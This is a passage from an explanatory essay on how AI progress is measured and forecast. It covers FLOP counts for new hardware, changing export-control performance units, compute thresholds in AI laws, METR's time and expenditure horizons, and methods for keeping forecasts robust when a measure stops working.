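Manufacturers count these as ordinary operations per second, but that figure means little unless they also state the accuracy, because the currents are noisy and the conductances drift. In 2023 IBM reported a chip with 35 million such cells that achieved up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt. Five of the chips ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights almost as accurately as ordinary software. Llama 3 8B has nearly 180 times as many weights. Training a network would be even harder than running one, because the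 chip would have to rewrite its cells constantly and precisely.

Photonic chips do similar multiplication with light. One component sets the brightness of a beam, another lets through a chosen fraction of it, and a detector adds up what arrives. The natural unit is again operations per second at a stated accuracy. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described a photonic processor that ran standard image and language networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, using about 80 watts. Rubin's 16-bit peak is about 60 times as high. The photonic processor also did roughly 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100 at its 16-bit peak.

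Neither technology would make the FLOP useless. Both perform the matrix multiplication that a digital chip would otherwise do, so a forecaster can count the digital operations they replace. If an analog chip trained large models at a tenth of today's cost, performance per dollar would jump by as much as the current trend delivers in 5.8 years. Forecasts that extrapolated the trend would be badly wrong, but the jump could still be measured in FLOPs.

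### Spikes and qubits

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells more closely. Their artificial neurons send a brief signal, called a spike, only when their input crosses a threshold, and a connection does almost no work when no spike arrives. Engineers count *synaptic operations*, each one spike passing through one connection.

Intel's Hala Point, a research system announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections and uses at most 2,600 watts. According to Intel, it can process 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, or 20 quadrillion ordinary 8-bit operations a second when it runs conventional networks. The second figure is about 50 times the first, but no fixed ratio converts one kind of operation to the other, because the work saved depends on how rarely the neurons fire. Counting neurons instead would repeat the problem with McCulloch's relays.

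Quantum computers are the hardest to measure in FLOPs. A *qubit* can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing the joint state of n qubits on an ordinary computer can take 2ⁿ numbers. For a few kinds of problem, a quantum computer can use these joint states to reach an answer in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Its capacity depends on how many qubits it has, how often its operations fail, and how many operations it can perform before errors ruin the result.

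Converting a quantum computer's work to FLOP gives absurd results. In 2024 Google said its 105-qubit Willow chip had taken under five minutes to do a calculation that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10²⁵ years. At 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, a supercomputer would do about 3 × 10⁵⁰ FLOP in that time, a billion times Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. But the calculation was sampling from random quantum circuits, and Willow couldn't train even a small language model.

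Engineers can combine physical qubits into fewer, more reliable *logical qubits*. In November 2025 Quantinuum introduced a 98-qubit machine and reported making 48 logical qubits with it. Training a language model means running trillions of tokens of ordinary text through billions of weights, and quantum computers have no known large advantage at that. If someone found such an advantage, forecasters would need to compare the time and cost of training the same model on quantum and conventional computers, because no single count of operations would apply to both.

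### Counting bits of information

Hawkins and Vuduc propose a unit that could in principle cover many of these machines. They treat a computer as a communication channel and ask how much the output reveals about the input. In information theory this is the *mutual information*,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the output Y is known. For one operation it cannot exceed the total length of the inputs or the total length of the outputs, whichever is smaller. A comparison that answers yes or no can yield at most one bit, however long the numbers it compares. A chip's capacity is the highest mutual information any mix of inputs could produce, multiplied by the number of operations a second.

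Noise automatically lowers the score. If each output bit has an independent 5% chance of flipping, the output carries about 29% less information. Multiplying by a number already known to be zero adds nothing to the score, so multiplications skipped for that reason don't count.

Hawkins and Vuduc have worked this out only for ordinary digital computing, leaving other hardware to future work. The unit could also miss speedups that matter to AI forecasts. Rubin does 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones, but each handles half as many bits, so both formats score the same in bits per second. A developer who can train an equally good model with 4-bit numbers would finish in about half the time, but a chart in bits would show no improvement.

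### How US export controls changed their unit

US officials use a performance threshold to decide which computers require an export licence, and they have changed its unit twice since 1991. They first used Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measure weighted an operation on b-bit numbers by 1/3 + b/96, so a 64-bit operation counted as 1 and an 8-bit operation as 0.42.

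For years officials kept this unit and raised the limits. The main national security limit rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) allowed exports of computers of up to 33,000 MTOPS to a middle group of countries under a licence exception, citing continuing advances in the industry.

By 2006, raising the limit was no longer enough. Cheap processors had gained instructions for handling short numbers, mainly for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting these instructions overstated some machines' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The old formula also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and mattered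 more for national security.

The new unit, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others to give a result in weighted teraflops (WT). The limit of 0.75 WT allowed 2.5 trillion operations a second on non-vector processors but only 0.83 trillion on vector ones. Officials rejected processor counts and formulas that included memory or link speed because these were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

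They also set a limit of 0.04 WT for software and technology, based on manufacturers' projections for the end of 2007, which included a 4 GHz Itanium chip. But clock speeds had already stalled, and the fastest Itanium of 2007 ran at 1.66 GHz.

Adjusted Peak Performance suits simulations of weapons but not AI. With the 0.3 weight, eight B200 chips score about 89 WT, while eight B300 chips score 3 WT even though they are faster at 4-bit arithmetic. Officials therefore added a measure for AI chips in 2022, now called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The table compares the weights under the three formulas.

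| Length of numbers | MTOPS formula | Adjusted Peak Performance | TPP, relative to 64-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-bit | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16-bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8-bit | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4-bit | 0.375 | 0 | 0.0625 |

TPP doesn't count operations that a chip skips because they involve zeros, and it uses the number format with the highest score. Rubin scores 140,000 with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, 64,000 with 16-bit numbers and about 2,100 with 64-bit numbers.

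The 2022 rule applied to chips with a score of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. Officials dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

That revision, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their *performance density*, roughly TPP per square millimetre of chip, was 5.92 or more. Without this rule, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a restricted one. It also clarified how to count operations, because companies had found several ways to do so.

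Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's 8-bit speed but about 20% more memory bandwidth. It could therefore write an answer for a single user faster than the H100, according to the formula for memory limits. In April 2025 the US government required export licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia said the requirement also covered chips with similar memory or link bandwidth.

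Officials rejected memory speed as a measure in 2006, but it is now part of the rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip meets conditions that include a TPP below 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth (the speed of its separate memory chips) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip that keeps all its memory on the processor, as Groq's does, would have a DRAM bandwidth of zero, however fast it was.

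Officials often control unfamiliar machines without using a common unit. The 2023 control list includes optical computers and "neural computers", which mimic neurons in hardware, regardless of speed. Controls on quantum computers, added in 2024, combine the number of qubits with their error rate.

### Compute thresholds in AI laws

AI laws that use training compute have so far measured it as a plain count of operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶.

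None of these thresholds adjusts for how many bits each number uses. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 Rubin chips at 40% of peak. The run would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 8 days with 4-bit numbers and 72 days with 16-bit numbers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warns that a count of training compute may also miss what reasoning models gain from the computation they do while answering.

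Europe's threshold is easier to change than California's. The European Commission must keep it in line with the technology and can amend it by delegated act, without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

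The AI Act counts floating-point operations, while SB 53 also counts integer operations. An analog chip performs neither when it multiplies with currents, so on a literal reading that work would count toward neither total. The Commission could still designate the resulting model as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities. SB 53 has no such alternative, since its definition of a frontier model depends on the number of operations.

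## How can a forecast be protected against a change of measure?

Forecasters can prepare for a kind of AI that nobody has built, even though they can't test it. The most direct way is to forecast the job done instead of the inputs, because functional measures such as the price of a calculation remained usable through several changes of technology. For AI, the candidates are the time horizon, ECI and a newer measure that METR calls the *expenditure horizon*.

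### Measuring agents in dollars

The expenditure horizon is the budget up to which an AI agent improves something at least as much as skilled people would for the same money. To find it, METR runs an agent with increasingly large budgets, which cover both the AI's running costs and its experiments, and plots how much the agent achieves. It then estimates how much people would achieve at each budget. Agents tend to make quick progress and then slow down, so the two curves cross, and the horizon is the budget at which they do.

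METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to cut the time by another 1%, which costs roughly $2,500. It gave six agent runs more than $10,000 in total and found expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. At $2,500 per 1%, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2%, or one second.

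Stating a forecast in dollars can help protect it against a change of measure, because every technology costs money. A brain-like AI on analog chips might perform no floating-point operations, but METR could still put it on the same chart.

The method needs a problem with a numerical score and fairly steady progress, which excludes much research. It also doesn't measure what people and agents could do together. It would stop working if an agent matched people at every budget, because the curves would never cross. METR would then report how much an agent costs for each 1% of improvement. This is a fairly safe way for a measure to fail, because the change would be as obvious as the disappearance of vacuum tubes.

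### Harder to measure

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". This is partly because computers cannot grade some of the work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two judgments show progress, but nobody can calculate a growth rate from them. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends in this kind of work will remain hard to establish.

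Longer tasks also cost more to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Two human attempts at each would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

As models approach the limit of the existing tasks, their scores depend more on how researchers analyse the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times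 could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time matters more for dates. If horizons double every four months, a constant 2.3-fold error shifts a forecast by about five months.

An error that grows over time damages a forecast more than a constant one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI with the length of real tasks that models complete inside companies, at an 80% success rate. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by 20 months at the same doubling time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

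The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, and company staff may give models impossible tasks. But unlike a benchmark, the comparison can test whether the number people forecast still represents the work they care about.

Time horizon could turn out to be like clock speed, which chip designers could raise by more than they raised performance. AI developers can similarly lengthen the time horizon by training models on software tasks that a computer can check. If reliability or judgement limits what people can use AI for, the horizon could keep rising while useful work grows more slowly. The horizon could also stall while models become cheaper, more reliable or better at working in teams.

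### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Even when scores are accurate, nobody knows whether equal steps on a capability scale represent equal amounts of capability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Measured in hours, that one update added more than all previous progress in AI, while on a logarithmic scale it added about one and a quarter doublings, and the data don't determine which description is right.

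Taking logarithms of task times doesn't make the steps equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from progress on the shorter tasks would overestimate progress on the longer ones.

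ECI has a similar weakness because the spacing between models depends partly on the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but move some models closer together and others further apart. Epoch AI would still rank them in nearly the same order, but a claim that progress had doubled in speed might depend on the choice of curve.

A forecast about a specific event avoids part of this problem. The date on which an agent first completes half the tasks in a named set doesn't depend on the scale used to plot progress. But extrapolating to that date still requires a scale, so a forecaster should try several. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data. They fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts, so publishing only one of the curves would hide most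 of the uncertainty.

### Splicing an old series to a new one

When a new technology arrives, a forecaster can keep using the old data. Statisticians who compile price indexes face the same problem when a shop replaces one product with another. They can record both products' prices in the same month and use the ratio to join the two series. AI forecasters can similarly test old and new methods side by side while both are in use.

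Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. In year 3 a new method appears, and a model trained with it on 10 units of compute matches the best old model, which took 100. The link between the two series is then 100 / 10 = 10, so the forecaster multiplies all later compute figures by 10.

| Year | Old method, units of compute | New method, units of compute | Spliced series, in old units |
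| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | – | 50 | 500 |
| 5 | – | 250 | 2,500 |

Without the link, the largest run appears to shrink from 100 units to 10, and a forecast based on raw compute would be 1.4 years too late from then on.

The forecaster should measure the link at two or more scales, because the saving may depend on scale. Suppose that for smaller models the link is only 4, so 1 unit of the new method matches 4 of the old. The link would then be growing 2.5-fold each time the new method gets ten times as much compute. If that continues, the 250 units in year 5 are worth about 9,000 old units instead of 2,500. The forecaster should extend such a pattern cautiously.

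Errors also accumulate when a series has several joins. If each of four joins is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the combined error is about 2.3-fold when the errors are independent and fivefold when they all go the same way. Nordhaus guarded against this by comparing the two ends of his computing index directly, and AI researchers can do the same by running very old models on new tests.

Linking an old measure to a new one is easy for a test suite. METR kept its method when it moved from the original time horizon tasks to a larger set, and a model that has attempted both sets provides a link. Hardware measures need similar links. The speed at which chips run models can improve much more than their FLOP per second, so Epoch AI has announced an Inference Performance Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Measuring the same chips both ways would connect the index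 to older figures.

Splicing training methods requires someone to keep training models the old way after developers have lost interest in it. Otherwise researchers have to train them that way years later, as they did to compare LSTMs with Transformers. Splicing also can't predict a substitution, because it needs the new technology to exist already, so it can only shorten the time during which a forecast is wrong.

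### Ranges for conversion factors

Before a substitution, forecasters can at least admit that they don't know the conversion factor. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's 2020 forecast for not doing this. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he objected that it treated the halving time of compute prices and the efficiency of algorithms as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

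GPT-3 and a model near Cotra's medium-horizon anchor are twelve orders of magnitude apart in training compute. If training compute grows as expected, closing that gap takes 25 years if algorithms improve 1.1-fold a year, about 22 at the expected 1.3-fold, and 13 at threefold. A forecaster in 2020 could have kept the same central estimate while giving a 10% chance to threefold or faster improvement, and would then also have given a 10% chance to arrival by about 2033.

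A symmetric range of growth rates produces a lopsided range of dates. If effective compute grows by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, it takes 24, 12 or 8 years to reach a threshold 12 orders of magnitude away. Slower growth adds 12 years to the middle case, while faster growth removes only four, so a forecaster who reports just the average rate leaves out the chance of a much later date.

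Hobbhahn's phrase "change over time" also matters because a forecast's range depends on whether its errors persist from year to year. Suppose the annual growth factor could be 1.5 times higher or lower than expected. If the error is the same every year, the forecast is off by a factor of 58 after ten years, whereas independent yearly errors partly cancel and typically leave it off by a factor of only 3.6. Cotra's actual error in algorithmic progress persisted for years, so a model that draws a new growth rate independently each year would give far too narrow a range.

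The range also has to include measurement error. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March she considered that much too conservative, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her forecast range for December. She had good reason to raise her forecast, but one measurement this uncertain could not show whether it was right.

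Choosing ranges is easy, but it doesn't help if the forecaster has the wrong kind of technology in mind. For example, a generous range for a vacuum tube's power use would not have included the transistor's.

### A yearly chance of substitution

A forecaster can account for an unknown technology by giving it a probability. If there is a 5% chance each year of a substitution that invalidates the conversion factor, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

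The 5% is a judgement that falls between two historical figures. AI Impacts' rate for very large jumps, about 0.1% a year, gives 1% over a decade. Computing changed its main component about once every eleven years in the mid-twentieth century, and that rate gives 61% over the same period.

The forecaster then has to decide what a substitution would do to the date. Suppose the original forecast has a median of 15 years, a 10% chance of arrival within 7.5 years and a 90% chance within 30. A substitution could lead to either of two branches:

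- In the early branch, the new technology needs much less compute, and the median falls to 8 years. That seven-year shift corresponds to a saving of about 600-fold if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 80,000-fold if it grows fivefold.
- In the late branch, current methods stop improving and their replacement has to catch up, so the median rises to 30 years.

Each branch has the same relative spread as the original forecast, which is lognormal. The table combines the branches with the original forecast, which always has a weight of 60%.

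| Forecast | 10% chance by year | Median | 90% chance by year | Arrives within 5 years | Takes over 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no substitution | 7.5 | 15 | 30 | 2% | 10% |
| 20% early, 20% late | 6.3 | 15.1 | 37 | 5% | 16% |
| 30% early, 10% late | 5.7 | 13.3 | 31 | 7% | 11% |
| 10% early, 30% late | 7.3 | 17.3 | 42 | 3% | 21% |

With an even split, the median hardly changes, but the chance of arrival within five years more than doubles. Someone who reads only the median would therefore miss a large difference that matters when preparing for an early arrival. At computing's historical rate of 61% a decade, again split evenly, the chance of arrival within five years is 7%, and the chance that it takes more than 30 years is 19%.

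The split between the branches is the weakest part, because no historical record gives it directly and because a view such as Byrnes's could support either branch. The table also leaves out substitutions after year ten, and it gives the late branch a small chance of a very early arrival, which isn't very realistic.

If the chance of a substitution is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 79%. A forecast that far ahead with no allowance for new methods depends on there being no substitution, which has only a 21% chance. This calculation supports Yudkowsky's argument that the 2050s were too late as a central date for AGI.

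With a constant rate, if a year passes without a substitution, the chance of one in the following ten years is still 40%. The forecaster should change the rate only in response to evidence, such as small training runs in which a new method improves unusually fast with scale.

### A forecast that uses no inputs

All these adjustments start from a forecast of compute or capability. A forecaster can also keep a separate model that would still work if every such measure failed. Tom Davidson developed one in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called *semi-informative priors*. The model treats the search for AGI as a series of attempts that could each succeed, and lowers the estimated chance of success after every failure.

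In the simplest version, each calendar year since the field began in 1956 is one attempt. If the first year had a chance of 1 in N, then after n years without success the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n)

Davidson's central choice for N was 300, based partly on how often people have achieved other ambitious research goals. After 70 years without AGI, the formula then gives a 1 in 370 chance of AGI in the next year and a 2.6% chance in the next ten. The ten-year figure is 5.6% if N is 100 and 0.9% if N is 1,000. Davidson also built versions that count researchers or compute as attempts. His overall central estimate, which also drew on those versions, was about 8% for AGI by 2036.

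The version based on years ignores everything people have learned about AI since 1956, so 2.6% is a poor main forecast. But this version needs no conversion factor, and no new technology can invalidate it. Giving it a 10% weight alongside the forecast with evenly split branches raises the chance of waiting more than 30 years from 16% to 24%. That is a sensible allowance in case the trends in use measure the wrong thing.

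Forecasters can also run other models in parallel. One could predict ECI from effective compute, another could extend the time horizon trend, and a third could track what companies pay for AI work. These models need different data as well as different equations. ECI and the time horizon both rely heavily on software tasks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because a flaw in such tests could affect both.

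### Deciding in advance when to rebuild

Running several models helps only if the forecaster acts when they disagree. Each disagreement is easy to explain away as it appears, so the forecaster should write down beforehand what would count as a failure. The thresholds below are illustrations, and a forecaster would set the actual ones from the normal scatter in the data.

| Event | Likely problem | Response |
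| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from two companies reach the predicted ECI with a tenth of the predicted compute | The conversion factor has jumped | Measure the saving and splice the series |
| Pretraining loss leaves its trend twice in a row while ECI stays on its own, as happened in 2026 | Loss and capability have separated | Stop using loss alone to date capabilities |
| The time horizon doubles twice while success on real company work barely changes | The tests no longer represent the job | Replace the tasks before extending the trend |

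To check for a change in trend, a forecaster can fit a straight line to past data, using a logarithmic scale if the measure grows exponentially, and calculate the standard deviation of the points around the line. A new point more than two standard deviations from the extended line is a warning that the measure may have left its trend.

Even if nothing has changed, about 5% of new points will fall outside a 95% prediction interval by chance. Someone who checks four measures every quarter makes 16 checks a year and has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two points in a row outside the interval on the same side cuts the annual chance to under 2%, if the errors are independent. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on ECI, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Under this rule, one such result deserves attention but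 is not enough to justify rebuilding the forecast.

The stricter rule takes longer to detect a real change. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 3, and its growth then doubles. New scores will typically be 3.75 points above the old line after one quarter, 7.5 after two and 11.25 after three. The second and third exceed the limit of 6, so the alarm goes off after about nine months.

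AI data also violate the assumption of independence. A company may release several models built on the same base, so two high scores in a row can amount to one piece of evidence. A line fitted to few points may also be wrong, which makes new points look surprising when they aren't.

Analysts often look for a break after seeing the chart and choose the date that makes it look most convincing, which produces more false alarms. The standard test compares the fit of a single line with the fit of two lines, one before a given date and one after. If the analyst searches for the best date, the test statistic has to be roughly twice as large as for a date chosen in advance to keep false alarms at 5%.

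*METR Time Horizons* describes a faster trend from 2024 that was speculative when its author first proposed it. Later data confirmed the trend, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months instead of every seven. A forecaster who had given the possible break some weight from the start, as a separate branch of the forecast, would have adapted sooner than one who waited for proof.

In a newer case, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this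 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and suggested another reading, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once with its Mythos models and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-off jump saves the same amount of time for every target, whereas a steeper slope saves more for distant ones. The table assumes an index that had been rising by 15 points a year and, where there is a jump, one of 10 points.

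| What changed | Years to gain 60 points | Years to gain 120 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Jump only | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old growth | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Twice the old growth | 2.0 | 4.0 |

dprkay accepts that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone. The other two explanations give nearly the same date for the nearer target, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between them yet. For the further one they differ by half a year, and later models will help to separate them.

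### What would have worked for tubes, horsepower and clock speed

In 1949, forecasters would have benefited most from assigning a yearly probability to the replacement of tubes. A test for trend breaks would have found nothing, because tube computers were getting lighter as forecast. But a 5% chance each year would have implied a 40% chance of replacement by 1959, the year IBM delivered the transistorized 7090. Bell Labs had already announced the transistor, which justified adding an early scenario with much lighter machines. Splicing would have helped later, when forecasters could compare the 7090 with its tube-based predecessor.

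Forecasts that used Britain's taxed horsepower needed regular checks of the conversion factor, the ratio of actual to rated power. This ratio rose by only about 4% a year, too smoothly for a trend-break test to detect. A rule to rebuild the forecast once the ratio reached 1.5 would have triggered a rebuild after about ten years. By the 1930s the check would have taken almost no effort, because carmakers printed both horsepower figures in a car's name.

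For clock speed, the trend-break test would have worked, but late. Intel's chips were already well below the industry's 2001 roadmap in 2005, so a rule that required two bad years would have flagged the problem in 2006, only a year before the industry cut its forecast. A parallel model based on heat would have flagged it four years before the cut, because by the 2003 roadmap's own figures, chips would have used about five times the power it allowed.
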